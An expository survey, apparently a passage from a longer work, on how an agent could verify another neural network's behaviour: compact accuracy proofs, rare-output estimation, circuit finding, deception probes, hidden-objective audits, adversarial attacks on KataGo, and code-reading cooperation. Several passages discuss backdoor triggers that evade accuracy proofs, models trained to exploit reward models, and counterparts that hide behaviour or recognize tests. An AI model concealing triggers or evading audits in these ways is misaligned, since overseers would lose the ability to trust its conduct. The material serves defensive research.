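Each proof establishes a lower bound on a network's average accuracy over all sequences. It combines a calculation that produces the bound from the network's weights with a general argument that the calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network with this architecture. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The table shows five of the 102 strategies that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues compared, with averages over the 151 networks.

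| Proof strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the network separately | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Approximate one component, with a better error bound | 2^21 | 63.3% |
| Approximate one component, with a simple error bound | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

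The second strategy relies on attention producing a weighted average. For the sequence 7, 20, 50, 31, it checks simpler sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, such as 7, 7, 50, 31 and 20, 20, 50, 31. If the network is right on all the simpler sequences built from these numbers, it must be right on the original. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points.

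Going below 2^25 operations means bounding parts of the network separately, which causes the same kind of error as interval arithmetic. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes z − y, with y between 0 and 10 and z between −1 and 1. The total is z, which is at least −1, but the separate minimums of 0 and −11 only prove that it is at least −11. If you know the second part depends mainly on y, you can move its average, −y, into the first part. The first part is then always 0 and the second is at least −1, which gives the correct bound. Without this trick, the 70.2% in the table would be 34.9%.

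The main obstacle is what Gross, Agrawal and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation of a network leaves something out, and a proof has to assume that the omitted part does the greatest possible damage. For example, if 10,000 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.01 at random, the size of their sum is usually around 1, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it can show that the terms don't all have the same sign. In the transformers, a single pattern (larger numbers get more attention) accounts for nearly all of one product of several weight matrices. Approximating the whole product by this pattern causes little error, but approximating each matrix separately gave a worst-case error orders of magnitude above the real one, which made the accuracy bound worthless. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel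 out in practice.

A proof of average accuracy also does not rule out a trigger. A network proven to be 95.3% accurate could still be wrong on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and a dishonest counterpart needs only one of these to use as a trigger.

### Beyond the largest of four numbers

Later work applied compact proofs to networks that perform modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) and related operations. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies a layer that approximately computes an integral. Running this layer on every input takes time proportional to the number of weights times the number of inputs. Understanding the integral lets researchers aim for a bound that can be computed in time proportional to their sum. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) converts its own explanation and earlier ones into accuracy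 guarantees, and argues that the earlier ones don't fully account for what the networks do. Proofs help compare explanations because a better explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof.

All of these networks learned a single mathematical task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the reliance on handwritten proofs as the key bottleneck for larger models. The paper proposes starting instead from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal values into features that are easier to interpret.

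Another approach is to prove results for a small region of inputs instead of all of them, as in a proof of local robustness. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from an observation about one input, such as which tokens get the most attention, and prove that it holds for every input in the region around it.

### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

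An agent that can't get a proof may instead estimate how often the counterpart would do something harmful. Random sampling gives a useful estimate only if the behavior is fairly common.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared ways to estimate much smaller probabilities. Wu and Hilton tested them on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of random text, such as strings of unrelated English words. For each combination of model and text type, they picked 256 tokens that the model ranks first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They measured the true frequencies with 2^32 (4.3 billion) runs of the model, but each estimation method could use only 2^16 (65,536).

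Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare output by making the output more common and then correcting for the change. Suppose a model refuses only if three particular words appear in three particular places, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The probability of a refusal is one in a billion. If you raise each word's probability to 1/2, the model refuses one time in eight. Each input that causes a refusal is (0.001/0.5)^3, or 8 billionths, as likely under the original probabilities as under the new ones. Multiplying 1/8 by 8 billionths recovers the original one in a billion. Wu and Hilton used the weights to calculate which tokens to make more common.

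Their other approach extrapolates from the model's internal values. One version records these values just before the output on 65,536 inputs and splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial records, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. Sorting the records allows this share to be counted without checking every pair.

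Importance sampling and extrapolation both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which is infeasible for a cryptographic trigger. Extrapolation doesn't need such inputs, but it assumes that the two parts are independent, and being uncorrelated doesn't make them independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no examples and estimates a probability of zero, while the independence assumption mainly leads to overestimates.

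The two kinds of error have different costs. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p with the formula

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The penalty is about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and about 1.4 for one ten times too high. This suits an agent for which missing a real danger is worse than investigating a false alarm.

### Estimates without running the network

In simple cases, an agent can calculate a probability without running the network. Suppose the two demands in the two-neuron example are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 50 dollars and a standard deviation of 1 dollar. Their difference is then normally distributed with a standard deviation of √2 dollars. The counterpart refuses if the gap exceeds 10 dollars, which has a probability of about 1.5 in a trillion, too small for any realistic number of samples to reveal.

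The calculation is exact because the difference of two normal variables is also normal. After a ReLU, the values no longer follow a normal distribution, so a deeper network needs an approximation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses cumulants, which are statistics that describe a distribution. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

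The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that estimates properties of a network's behavior from its weights instead of by sampling. In tests on ReLU networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, the algorithm in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. In theory, its advantage grows in proportion to the width of the network, at a fixed depth and for small enough errors. The advantage is even larger for rare events. With about as much arithmetic as N samples would take, the estimate was sometimes within 30% of the true value for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N. However, the code often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimized it for the hardware.

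The method depends on the weights being random. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would have to identify which ones to track. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* reports partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer is trained. It also states a conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that allows an algorithm to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The algorithm must use the network's structure rather than a sample of its outputs.

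Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare disaster. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing the disaster directly would take around 10^18. But this estimate depends on the conditions being independent. Someone could build a network in which a secret trigger sets off all three together, and the estimate would then be far too low. A sound verifier avoids this error because it doesn't rely on such assumptions.

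The Alignment Research Center proposes to build the explanation during training, alongside the weights, and its algorithm would use the explanation without checking it. This could suit a developer who examines its own model. An agent that receives finished weights would have to rely on an explanation from the counterpart, which may be lying. The Center also considers a version with checkable explanations, but this would multiply the allowed running time by the number of parameters, which is probably infeasible.

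### How much researchers understand so far

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as a challenge to other researchers. Some of the networks take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest. The table shows the three networks that *AlgZoo* describes in detail.

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | How well they understand it |
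|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

The smallest network divides the plane of possible inputs into a few wedges, and a simple formula determines its answer in each. Checking the wedges one by one shows that its decision boundary is very slightly off the correct line, and the angle between the two gives the error rate. In the 432-parameter network, the researchers found neurons that track the largest number so far, or the largest with one number left out. They could explain 5 of the 16 hidden neurons this way, but most of the other 11 have too many connections to explain like this.

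The Alignment Research Center has a strict standard for understanding a network. An estimate of the network's accuracy, calculated from its weights, must be as precise as one obtained by sampling with the same amount of computation. The compact proofs for the much larger max-of-four transformers didn't have to meet this standard. The Center would regard meeting it for the 432-parameter network as a major research breakthrough, and doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding its models. Language models, which have billions of parameters, can easily perform the same tasks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states that developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind their own systems' capabilities.

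### The complexity of finding circuits

Much interpretability research looks for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces a particular behavior on its own. This is a more modest goal than fully understanding the network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examine how hard it is to find circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, which are ordinary layered networks without attention. They distinguish circuits that must work for one given input from those that must work for every input.

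| Task | One input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Check that removing any k neurons from a given set leaves the output unchanged | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a circuit of any size that gives the network's output, and one neuron it can't do without | Polynomial time | Unknown |

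The agent can check a proposed circuit for one input by running it once. To check it for every input, the agent has to compare the circuit with the whole network, which is itself a verification problem. This raises the first task to the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which also came up for fixed triggers. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the smallest such circuit is hard to find even approximately, and that this remains hard when the network's depth is limited.

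The last task in the table is easy because a working circuit of any size is acceptable. You can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit gives the right output and needs the neuron you put back, but it may still contain many neurons that contribute nothing. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method also removes components one by one, and they think this helps explain why it sometimes finds interesting circuits that are too large or fail on new inputs.

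These results concern the worst case. Trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far is against it. SAT solvers may handle many of the NP-complete versions. If the set of neurons in the third task is small, the agent can try every combination, which is about a million for 20 neurons. *MechRL* (2026) trained a program to search for circuits using twelve behaviors of a model, and the program then found faithful circuits for other behaviors without a new search for each.

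Finding a circuit doesn't establish how the network behaves on other inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites experiments in which the circuits found by a common method changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts.

### Probes and audits

Probes take less work than other ways of using a model's internal values. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these values, trained to be high for one kind of text and low for another. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive responses, then tested them on more realistic cases from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, such as concealing insider trading. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They considered this promising for monitoring but not yet a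 robust defense.

An alarm from the probe is weak evidence that a response is deceptive if deception is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, and the probe catches 95 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest responses, or 999, fewer than 9% of the flagged responses are deceptive. An alarm is a reason to look more closely at a response. A response that raises no alarm could still be deceptive in a way that the probe's training examples didn't cover.

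An audit looks for a lasting objective behind a model's behavior. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit known errors in reward models, the programs that score responses during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective. Their methods included unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal values into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

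If an audit finds a suspected objective, the agent can test it by writing prompts on which the objective predicts unusual behavior, and any violation this produces is a counterexample. If the audit finds nothing, its value depends on how often the same methods find objectives planted for practice. The three successful teams all found the same planted objective, and they had training data that a counterpart may not share. The theorems on undetectable backdoors also apply to audits of the weights.

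## Strategic properties in games that can be written down

Some strategic properties, such as whether a counterpart repays cooperation or can be cheated, can be defined exactly when the agents play a game with a fixed list of moves and payoffs. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, where two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs in dollars, with ours first.

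| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| We cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| We defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. If the same players meet repeatedly, cooperating can earn a player more than defecting, because each can respond to what the other did before.

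### Checking every history

Suppose the counterpart's network takes the last k rounds as input and outputs a move. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4^k histories: 4 for k = 1, about a million for k = 10, and about 10^30 for k = 50. If the agent can run the network on all of them, it can answer any question about the counterpart's next move, however many weights the network has. A million runs are easy, but 10^30 would take about 40 trillion years at a billion runs per second.

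But many of these histories are irrelevant to a particular property. To check "never defects first", we only need the histories in which both players have always cooperated. Once we defect, the counterpart can no longer break the rule, and if it has already defected, the check has found the violation. There is one such history for each length from 0 (the opening move) to k (a full window), so k + 1 runs are enough. For k = 50, that is 51 runs instead of 10^30.

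Many networks never output a probability of exactly zero, so the claim that they "never" defect is strictly false. The agent can instead check that the probability of defecting is below, say, one in a million in each of the 51 cases.

"Cooperates whenever we cooperated in the last round" is harder to check because it covers half of all histories. A verifier can avoid listing them by treating our last k moves as inputs between 0 and 1 and trying to prove the rule for the whole box. In the worst case, checking the rule is as hard as the maximum-cut problem, because the counterpart could use our moves to assign a graph's vertices to the two sides of a cut and defect if the cut reaches a certain size. Fixing our last move doesn't make the problem easier, because swapping the two sides leaves the cut unchanged.

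### Best responses

A best response is a policy that earns the highest possible payoff against a given opponent. If the opponent's policy is fixed and known, it can be treated as part of the environment, so finding a best response is a planning problem.

Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies our previous move. Suppose a dollar in the next round is worth γ dollars now, with γ between 0 and 1. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) proves that against a policy that depends only on the last k rounds, some best response also depends only on the last k rounds and never randomizes. Against tit-for-tat, this leaves three patterns of play, and the table shows the total value of each.

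| Our play | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.75 | 6.00 | 30.00 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5.21 | 6.67 | 26.32 |
| Always defect | 5.25 | 6.00 | 14.00 |

Cooperating is the best response whenever γ is at least 2/3. This proves a strategic property of the counterpart, that cheating it earns us no more than cooperating. At γ = 0.9, the relationship is worth 30 dollars to us.

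For longer memories, the agent can work out the value of every history from the values of the histories that can follow it. This is practical for k = 10 but not for k = 50. The method requires knowing the counterpart's policy. If the counterpart secretly picks one of several policies at the start, Zhu and Lin show that the best response may need to remember more than any fixed number of rounds and is hard to compute. An agent that has the weights of the policy in use avoids this problem.

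Logics of strategic ability express more general claims of this kind. The temporal logic that Hosseini and colleagues use describes what happens on the runs of a system. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can also express that a group of agents has a strategy that guarantees an outcome, whatever the others do. In the earlier bargaining example, with a starting gap of 30 dollars, the claim "we can make the counterpart sign by the fifth round" is true because moving one dollar closer each round achieves it.

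Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL\*AS*, list the computational complexity of checking such claims on systems with finitely many states. Checking takes polynomial time for ATL, but for a richer version called ATL\* the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2^n). Their tool doesn't handle neural networks. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems*, applied a version of ATL with a limited number of steps to agents that perceive through neural networks and choose actions by ordinary rules. They translated the question into mixed-integer programs, as some verifiers do for a single pass through a network.

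### Best responses that no program can find

If a game goes on forever and the counterpart's memory can grow without limit, a best response may exist that no computer program can play. Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved this for players who care about their average payoff per round. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved it for a large class of games in which later payoffs count for less.

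Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games*, give a construction that works for the prisoner's dilemma as follows. Number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. In rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the counterpart treats our move as a guess about the next program on the list, when that program receives its own number as input:

- if the program stops and outputs 0, the right guess is "cooperate"
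- if it stops and outputs anything else, the right guess is "defect"
- if it never stops, either guess is fine

The counterpart can't determine the right answer immediately, but in every round it spends a little longer running the programs it has already asked about. It defects forever if it discovers a wrong guess or if we defect in any ordinary round. Otherwise it cooperates.

A player who always guesses right earns an average of 3 dollars per round, the most anyone can earn against this counterpart. The guessing rounds become so rare that they don't affect the average.

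No program can always guess right. Suppose a program F plays for us. We can write another program, G, that takes a number n, simulates the game to find F's guess about program n, and outputs 1 if the guess is "cooperate" and 0 if it is "defect". G is also on the list, with some number g. If F guesses "cooperate" for g, G outputs 1 on its own number and the right guess was "defect". If F guesses "defect", G outputs 0 and the right guess was "cooperate". F is therefore wrong about g, the counterpart eventually finds out, and our average falls to at most 1 dollar.

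An agent that has its counterpart's complete source code can still be unable to compute a best response. Dargaj and Simonsen prove that this can happen in every repeated two-player game with average payoffs, except those in which a player can always get its highest possible payoff by reacting to the other's current move. They credit Fortnow and Whang with a stronger result for the prisoner's dilemma, where no program gets close to the best payoff against a certain counterpart that runs in polynomial time.

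These results matter less for a policy with fixed, finite memory. Nachbar and Zame note that such a policy always has a best response with finite memory, and that an ordinary algorithm can find it. If later payoffs count for less, a program can also get as close to the best payoff as we like. With γ = 0.9, all payoffs after round 81 are together worth less than a cent, so planning the first 81 rounds is enough. But trying every sequence of 81 moves would take about 2 × 10^24 runs.

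### Exploitability

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The value of such a game is the average result when both sides play optimally. A policy's exploitability is how much more than this value an opponent can win on average by playing the best response to that policy.

The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. If a policy plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, so the policy's exploitability is 0.1 points per round. A policy that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, and only a policy that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

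In card games and other games with hidden information, researchers can calculate exploitability exactly if the game is small enough. For reference, *BluffJAX*, a 2026 collection of such games, gives the exploitability of a policy that picks moves at random as 0.46 in Kuhn poker and 2.37 in Leduc poker, both tiny versions of poker.

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) did the same for neural network policies in five much larger games. One is a form of tic-tac-toe in which neither player sees the other's moves, and a player who picks an occupied square loses the turn. It has 27 billion states, but only 23 million situations that a policy can tell apart, because a policy can react only to what its player has seen. Calculating a policy's exploitability in any of the five games takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds, and the result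 covers every possible opponent.

The networks had three layers of 512 neurons, bigger than any of the controllers in ARCH-COMP. Their size matters little here because the calculation needs only the policy's move probabilities in each situation, not an analysis of individual neurons. The size of the game is what limits the method. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) could calculate exploitability for games with up to 52 million situations. For Dou Dizhu, a three-player card game with at least 10^53 situations, and for two-player no-limit poker, they had to compare their policy with other programs. In poker, it won slightly over a million hands against a strong program called Slumbot, but that is weak evidence of how much a different opponent could win from it.

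A policy with low exploitability can still be unpleasant to deal with. In the prisoner's dilemma, a policy that always defects can't be exploited, because it never lets its opponent earn more than 1 dollar per round, but it also makes mutual cooperation impossible.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

When the game is too big to calculate the counterpart's exploitability exactly, the agent can train an opponent to beat the counterpart. The amount this opponent wins is a lower bound on the counterpart's exploitability.

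Wang, Gleave and colleagues tried this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its weights directly. Their adversary played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and used that copy to predict replies when planning its own moves.

One adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took about 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers patched KataGo against this trick, a second adversary learned to make it build a ring-shaped group of stones and then fail to defend the group from capture. This adversary won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without looking ahead, and 95.7% when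 KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even with 10 million positions per move, KataGo lost 72% of the games.

The adversaries lose to amateurs. They beat KataGo only by steering it into positions that it evaluates incorrectly and that almost never came up when it trained against itself.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. For the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from the known attack to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of alternating attack and defense. For the third, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, in case the vulnerability came from KataGo's type of network. They then trained new adversaries against each program.

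| Defended program | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses helped. The program from the nine rounds beat nearly all the earlier adversaries, and the adversary that won 81% of games against it won only 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. But defending against known attacks didn't stop new ones, most of which were variations on the ring. The 81% adversary needed less than 5% of the computation that went into the program it beat.

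A counterpart's excellent record against ordinary opponents therefore doesn't show how it will do against one that studies it. The counterpart also has a reason to withhold its weights, because anyone who can run its network in private can try to train an adversary against it. Trying this takes much less work than proving that no adversary would succeed.

### Agents that read each other's code

Sharing code can also make cooperation possible where it would otherwise fail. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players normally defect. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who each submit a program that can read the other's source code before it moves. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each earns 3 dollars. A player who submits a different one faces a defector and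 earns at most 1 dollar, so neither has a reason to switch.

This program is too strict to be practical, since an extra space in the other program's code is enough to make it defect. It would be better to predict what the other program will do. But our program can't do this by running the other one if that one also runs ours, because each simulation would start another and neither program would finish.

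*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the simulation with a search for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, which says that if a proof system can prove "if statement S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If S is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and S is true. The proof system can prove this implication from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove S, so both FairBots find their proofs and cooperate. The two programs don't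 have to be identical, or even written in the same programming language.

FairBot's search has no time limit, so it might never finish. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) limits the length of the proofs that each program searches. It proves a version of Löb's theorem for this case and shows that the programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

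### Why neural networks don't fit

The argument about FairBot depends on a single explicit line of code, "if you find a proof, cooperate", which a trained network does not contain. Even if a network behaved exactly like FairBot, proving that it did would require reasoning about millions of weighted sums, and would run into the same difficulties as other verification of large networks.

Size is also a problem, because a network has to take its counterpart's weights as input to respond to the counterpart's exact policy. In an ordinary layered network, each input needs at least one weight of its own, and the output needs at least one more. A network that reads all of another network's weights must therefore have more weights than that network, so two such networks can't both read each other in full. A transformer avoids this limit by using the same weights for every item it reads, but reading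 a model with a billion weights would still require an input of at least a billion numbers.

An agent can instead put the condition in a short program around its network. The program might run a verifier on the counterpart's network and allow a deal only if the verifier proves that the counterpart signs whenever the demands are within ten dollars of each other. The counterpart can read this program easily. But the verifier must be able to settle the condition, and it usually can't settle "will cooperate with me if I cooperate with it" when the decision comes from a large network.

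In *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) propose a partial substitute that doesn't need proofs. Each agent sees a single number that measures how different the two policies are, and can cooperate if the number is low enough. An agent that changes its policy to defect more often becomes less similar to the other agent, which may then defect too. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this number allows the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the other agent's code. In their experiments, neural networks learned to cooperate this way with simple training methods.

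The result assumes that the number is reported truthfully and measures how similarly the agents behave. If the agents compare weights directly, two networks that behave identically can look very different, because reordering the neurons in a layer changes the list of weights but not the output. If they compare outputs on a million test inputs, a counterpart can use the three-neuron bump described earlier to defect on an input that none of the tests cover.

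## Why proof does not reach open-ended strategic conduct

In the prisoner's dilemma, betrayal is a single move, so an agent can check for it, but most dealings have no fixed list of moves. Suppose a language-model agent will buy goods from us for a year. It will write emails, make promises, pay invoices and hear from our rivals. We have its weights and want to prove that it will not deceive or betray us.

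The argument that we can't has four premises:

1. A proof needs a formal predicate, which is a rule that settles for every possible case whether it counts as deception or betrayal.
2. Deception and good faith depend on beliefs, intentions and effects that the weights alone don't fix.
3. The claim covers every partner, history and situation that the counterpart might meet, and nobody can list or model them all.
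4. Even with a predicate and a model, the check would be far beyond present tools.

The conclusion is only that nobody can currently prove the claim. The counterpart may still be perfectly honest.

### What would count as deception

Suppose the counterpart, a neural network, writes that its payment to us left its bank on Friday. The message is a lie if the payment didn't leave, the counterpart knew this, and it wanted us to believe otherwise. The first condition can't be checked from the weights, because given the same inputs, the network writes the same sentence whether or not the payment left.

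We could replace deception with a property a program can check, such as "the counterpart never reports a payment date that differs from the date in its records". If the records are part of the network's input, this is an ordinary specification, and a proof of it would rule out one common lie. But the counterpart could still mislead us without breaking the rule, by writing "we sent a payment on Friday" when the payment went to somebody else, or by failing to mention that it has asked the bank to cancel. We could add a rule for each trick we think of, but a counterpart that knows our rules could look for a trick they don't cover.

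The second premise also seems too strong. If the counterpart has beliefs and intentions, its network computes them, so the weights and inputs together determine them. But to use them in a proof, we would need a formula that takes the network's internal values and returns whether, for example, the counterpart believes that the payment left. A probe is such a formula, but researchers fit probes to examples, and a theorem about a probe's output applies to the belief itself only as far as the probe is accurate. BEAVER's bounds similarly depend on the accuracy of its toxicity classifier.

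### Why a policy does not reveal its aims

Even complete knowledge of a policy doesn't establish what the agent wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They wrote about inferring human preferences from behavior, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the agent being human. So we can't establish from the policy alone that the counterpart values our long-term business, and then use that to infer how it will behave in situations we never checked.

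They divide an agent into two parts. A reward function R scores every action in every state, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy π. The observer knows only that

p(R) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. The policy alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. The table shows three explanations of the two-neuron counterpart, which signs when the demands are at most 10 dollars apart.

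| Reward function | Planner | What the counterpart wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for signing when the gap is at most 10 and for walking away when it is larger, otherwise 0 | Choose the highest reward | To do what it does |
| −1 for those same actions, otherwise 0 | Choose the lowest reward | To do the opposite of what it does |
| 0 for everything | Ignore the reward | Nothing |

All three predict the same decision on every offer. The second looks absurd, but scientists' usual way of ruling out absurd explanations, preferring simple ones, does little to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to this length, since the program needs only two extra minus signs. An agent that wants to cooperate and is good at it is therefore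 about as simple as one that wants to betray us and is consistently bad at it.

The explanations in the table are also close to the simplest possible ones, because a short program can build each of them from the policy. A realistic account of a person, including all their particular biases, is probably more complex than any of them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point qualitatively but do not prove it, and their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

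"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that an observer needs normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like, and that these can't be learned from observation alone. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share such assumptions, but those assumptions may not suit a neural network.

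An agent that has its counterpart's weights knows more than just the counterpart's policy, because it can also see how the network reaches its decisions. If one part of the network scores the options and another picks the option with the highest score, this is evidence against the explanation that the counterpart wants nothing. It doesn't rule out the explanation that the counterpart wants the opposite of what it picks, because picking the highest score is the same as flipping the sign of every score and picking the lowest. To rule that out, we would have to assume that an agent generally wants what it picks. This assumption is mild, but we can't derive it from the weights.

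An agent that could predict everything its counterpart will do would not need to know the counterpart's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer with this ability, who could look for betrayals directly. But an agent that holds the counterpart's weights can predict its actions only on the inputs the agent runs, so knowing the counterpart's aims would help it predict actions on the rest.

### Models of the world

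A proof doesn't need to list every case, so the third premise is open to objection. A verifier can cover infinitely many offers with one box, and "every text of up to a million tokens" is an easy set to define. But the specification must also determine which replies to each text would be a betrayal, and this often depends on facts outside the text. For example, refusing to pay an invoice is ordinary caution unless the goods arrived, in which case it breaches the agreement.

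David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 to supply such facts with a mathematical model. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model

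The closed-loop proofs about braking cars and quadrotors already rely on a model of the world. For a similar proof about our trading partner, that model would have to include warehouses, banks and the people who read the partner's messages.

In the same year, Andrew Dickson objected that nobody can build good enough models for the threats that matter most. A proof holds in the world only as far as the model is accurate, and people are much harder to model than cars. Even for aircraft, the VerticalCAS results depended on the model of the pilot.

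The model can allow a range of outcomes at each step, as some closed-loop proofs do. This works well where physics limits what can happen, but badly for a message to a person. If the model allows the reader to react in any way, almost any message could lead to harm, so even an honest policy would fail the check. If the model excludes some reactions, somebody has to justify the exclusion, and a proof about the network can't provide that justification.

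The proposal is strongest for narrow tasks in well-understood surroundings. Nobody has produced a realistic world model in which "will not betray its trading partner" is formally stated, and Dickson's objection suggests that more effort alone would not produce one.

### The cost of the check

The fourth premise is true now but may not stay true, because verifiers are improving quickly, as the ACAS Xu results show. The counterpart could also do the harder work of finding a proof and send it to us to check.

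Proof methods are still very far from handling a strategic agent. The compact proofs covered tiny transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, while a trading agent would have billions of weights and act for a year. A counterpart that wants to hide something can also deliberately choose a network that is hard to check. Faster verifiers might eventually make this premise false, but they wouldn't affect the other three.

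### Tests that a policy can recognize

Some papers from 2026 argue for the stronger claim that certain kinds of certification are impossible whatever tools we have. They differ in what they prove and in whether their results apply to one particular network.

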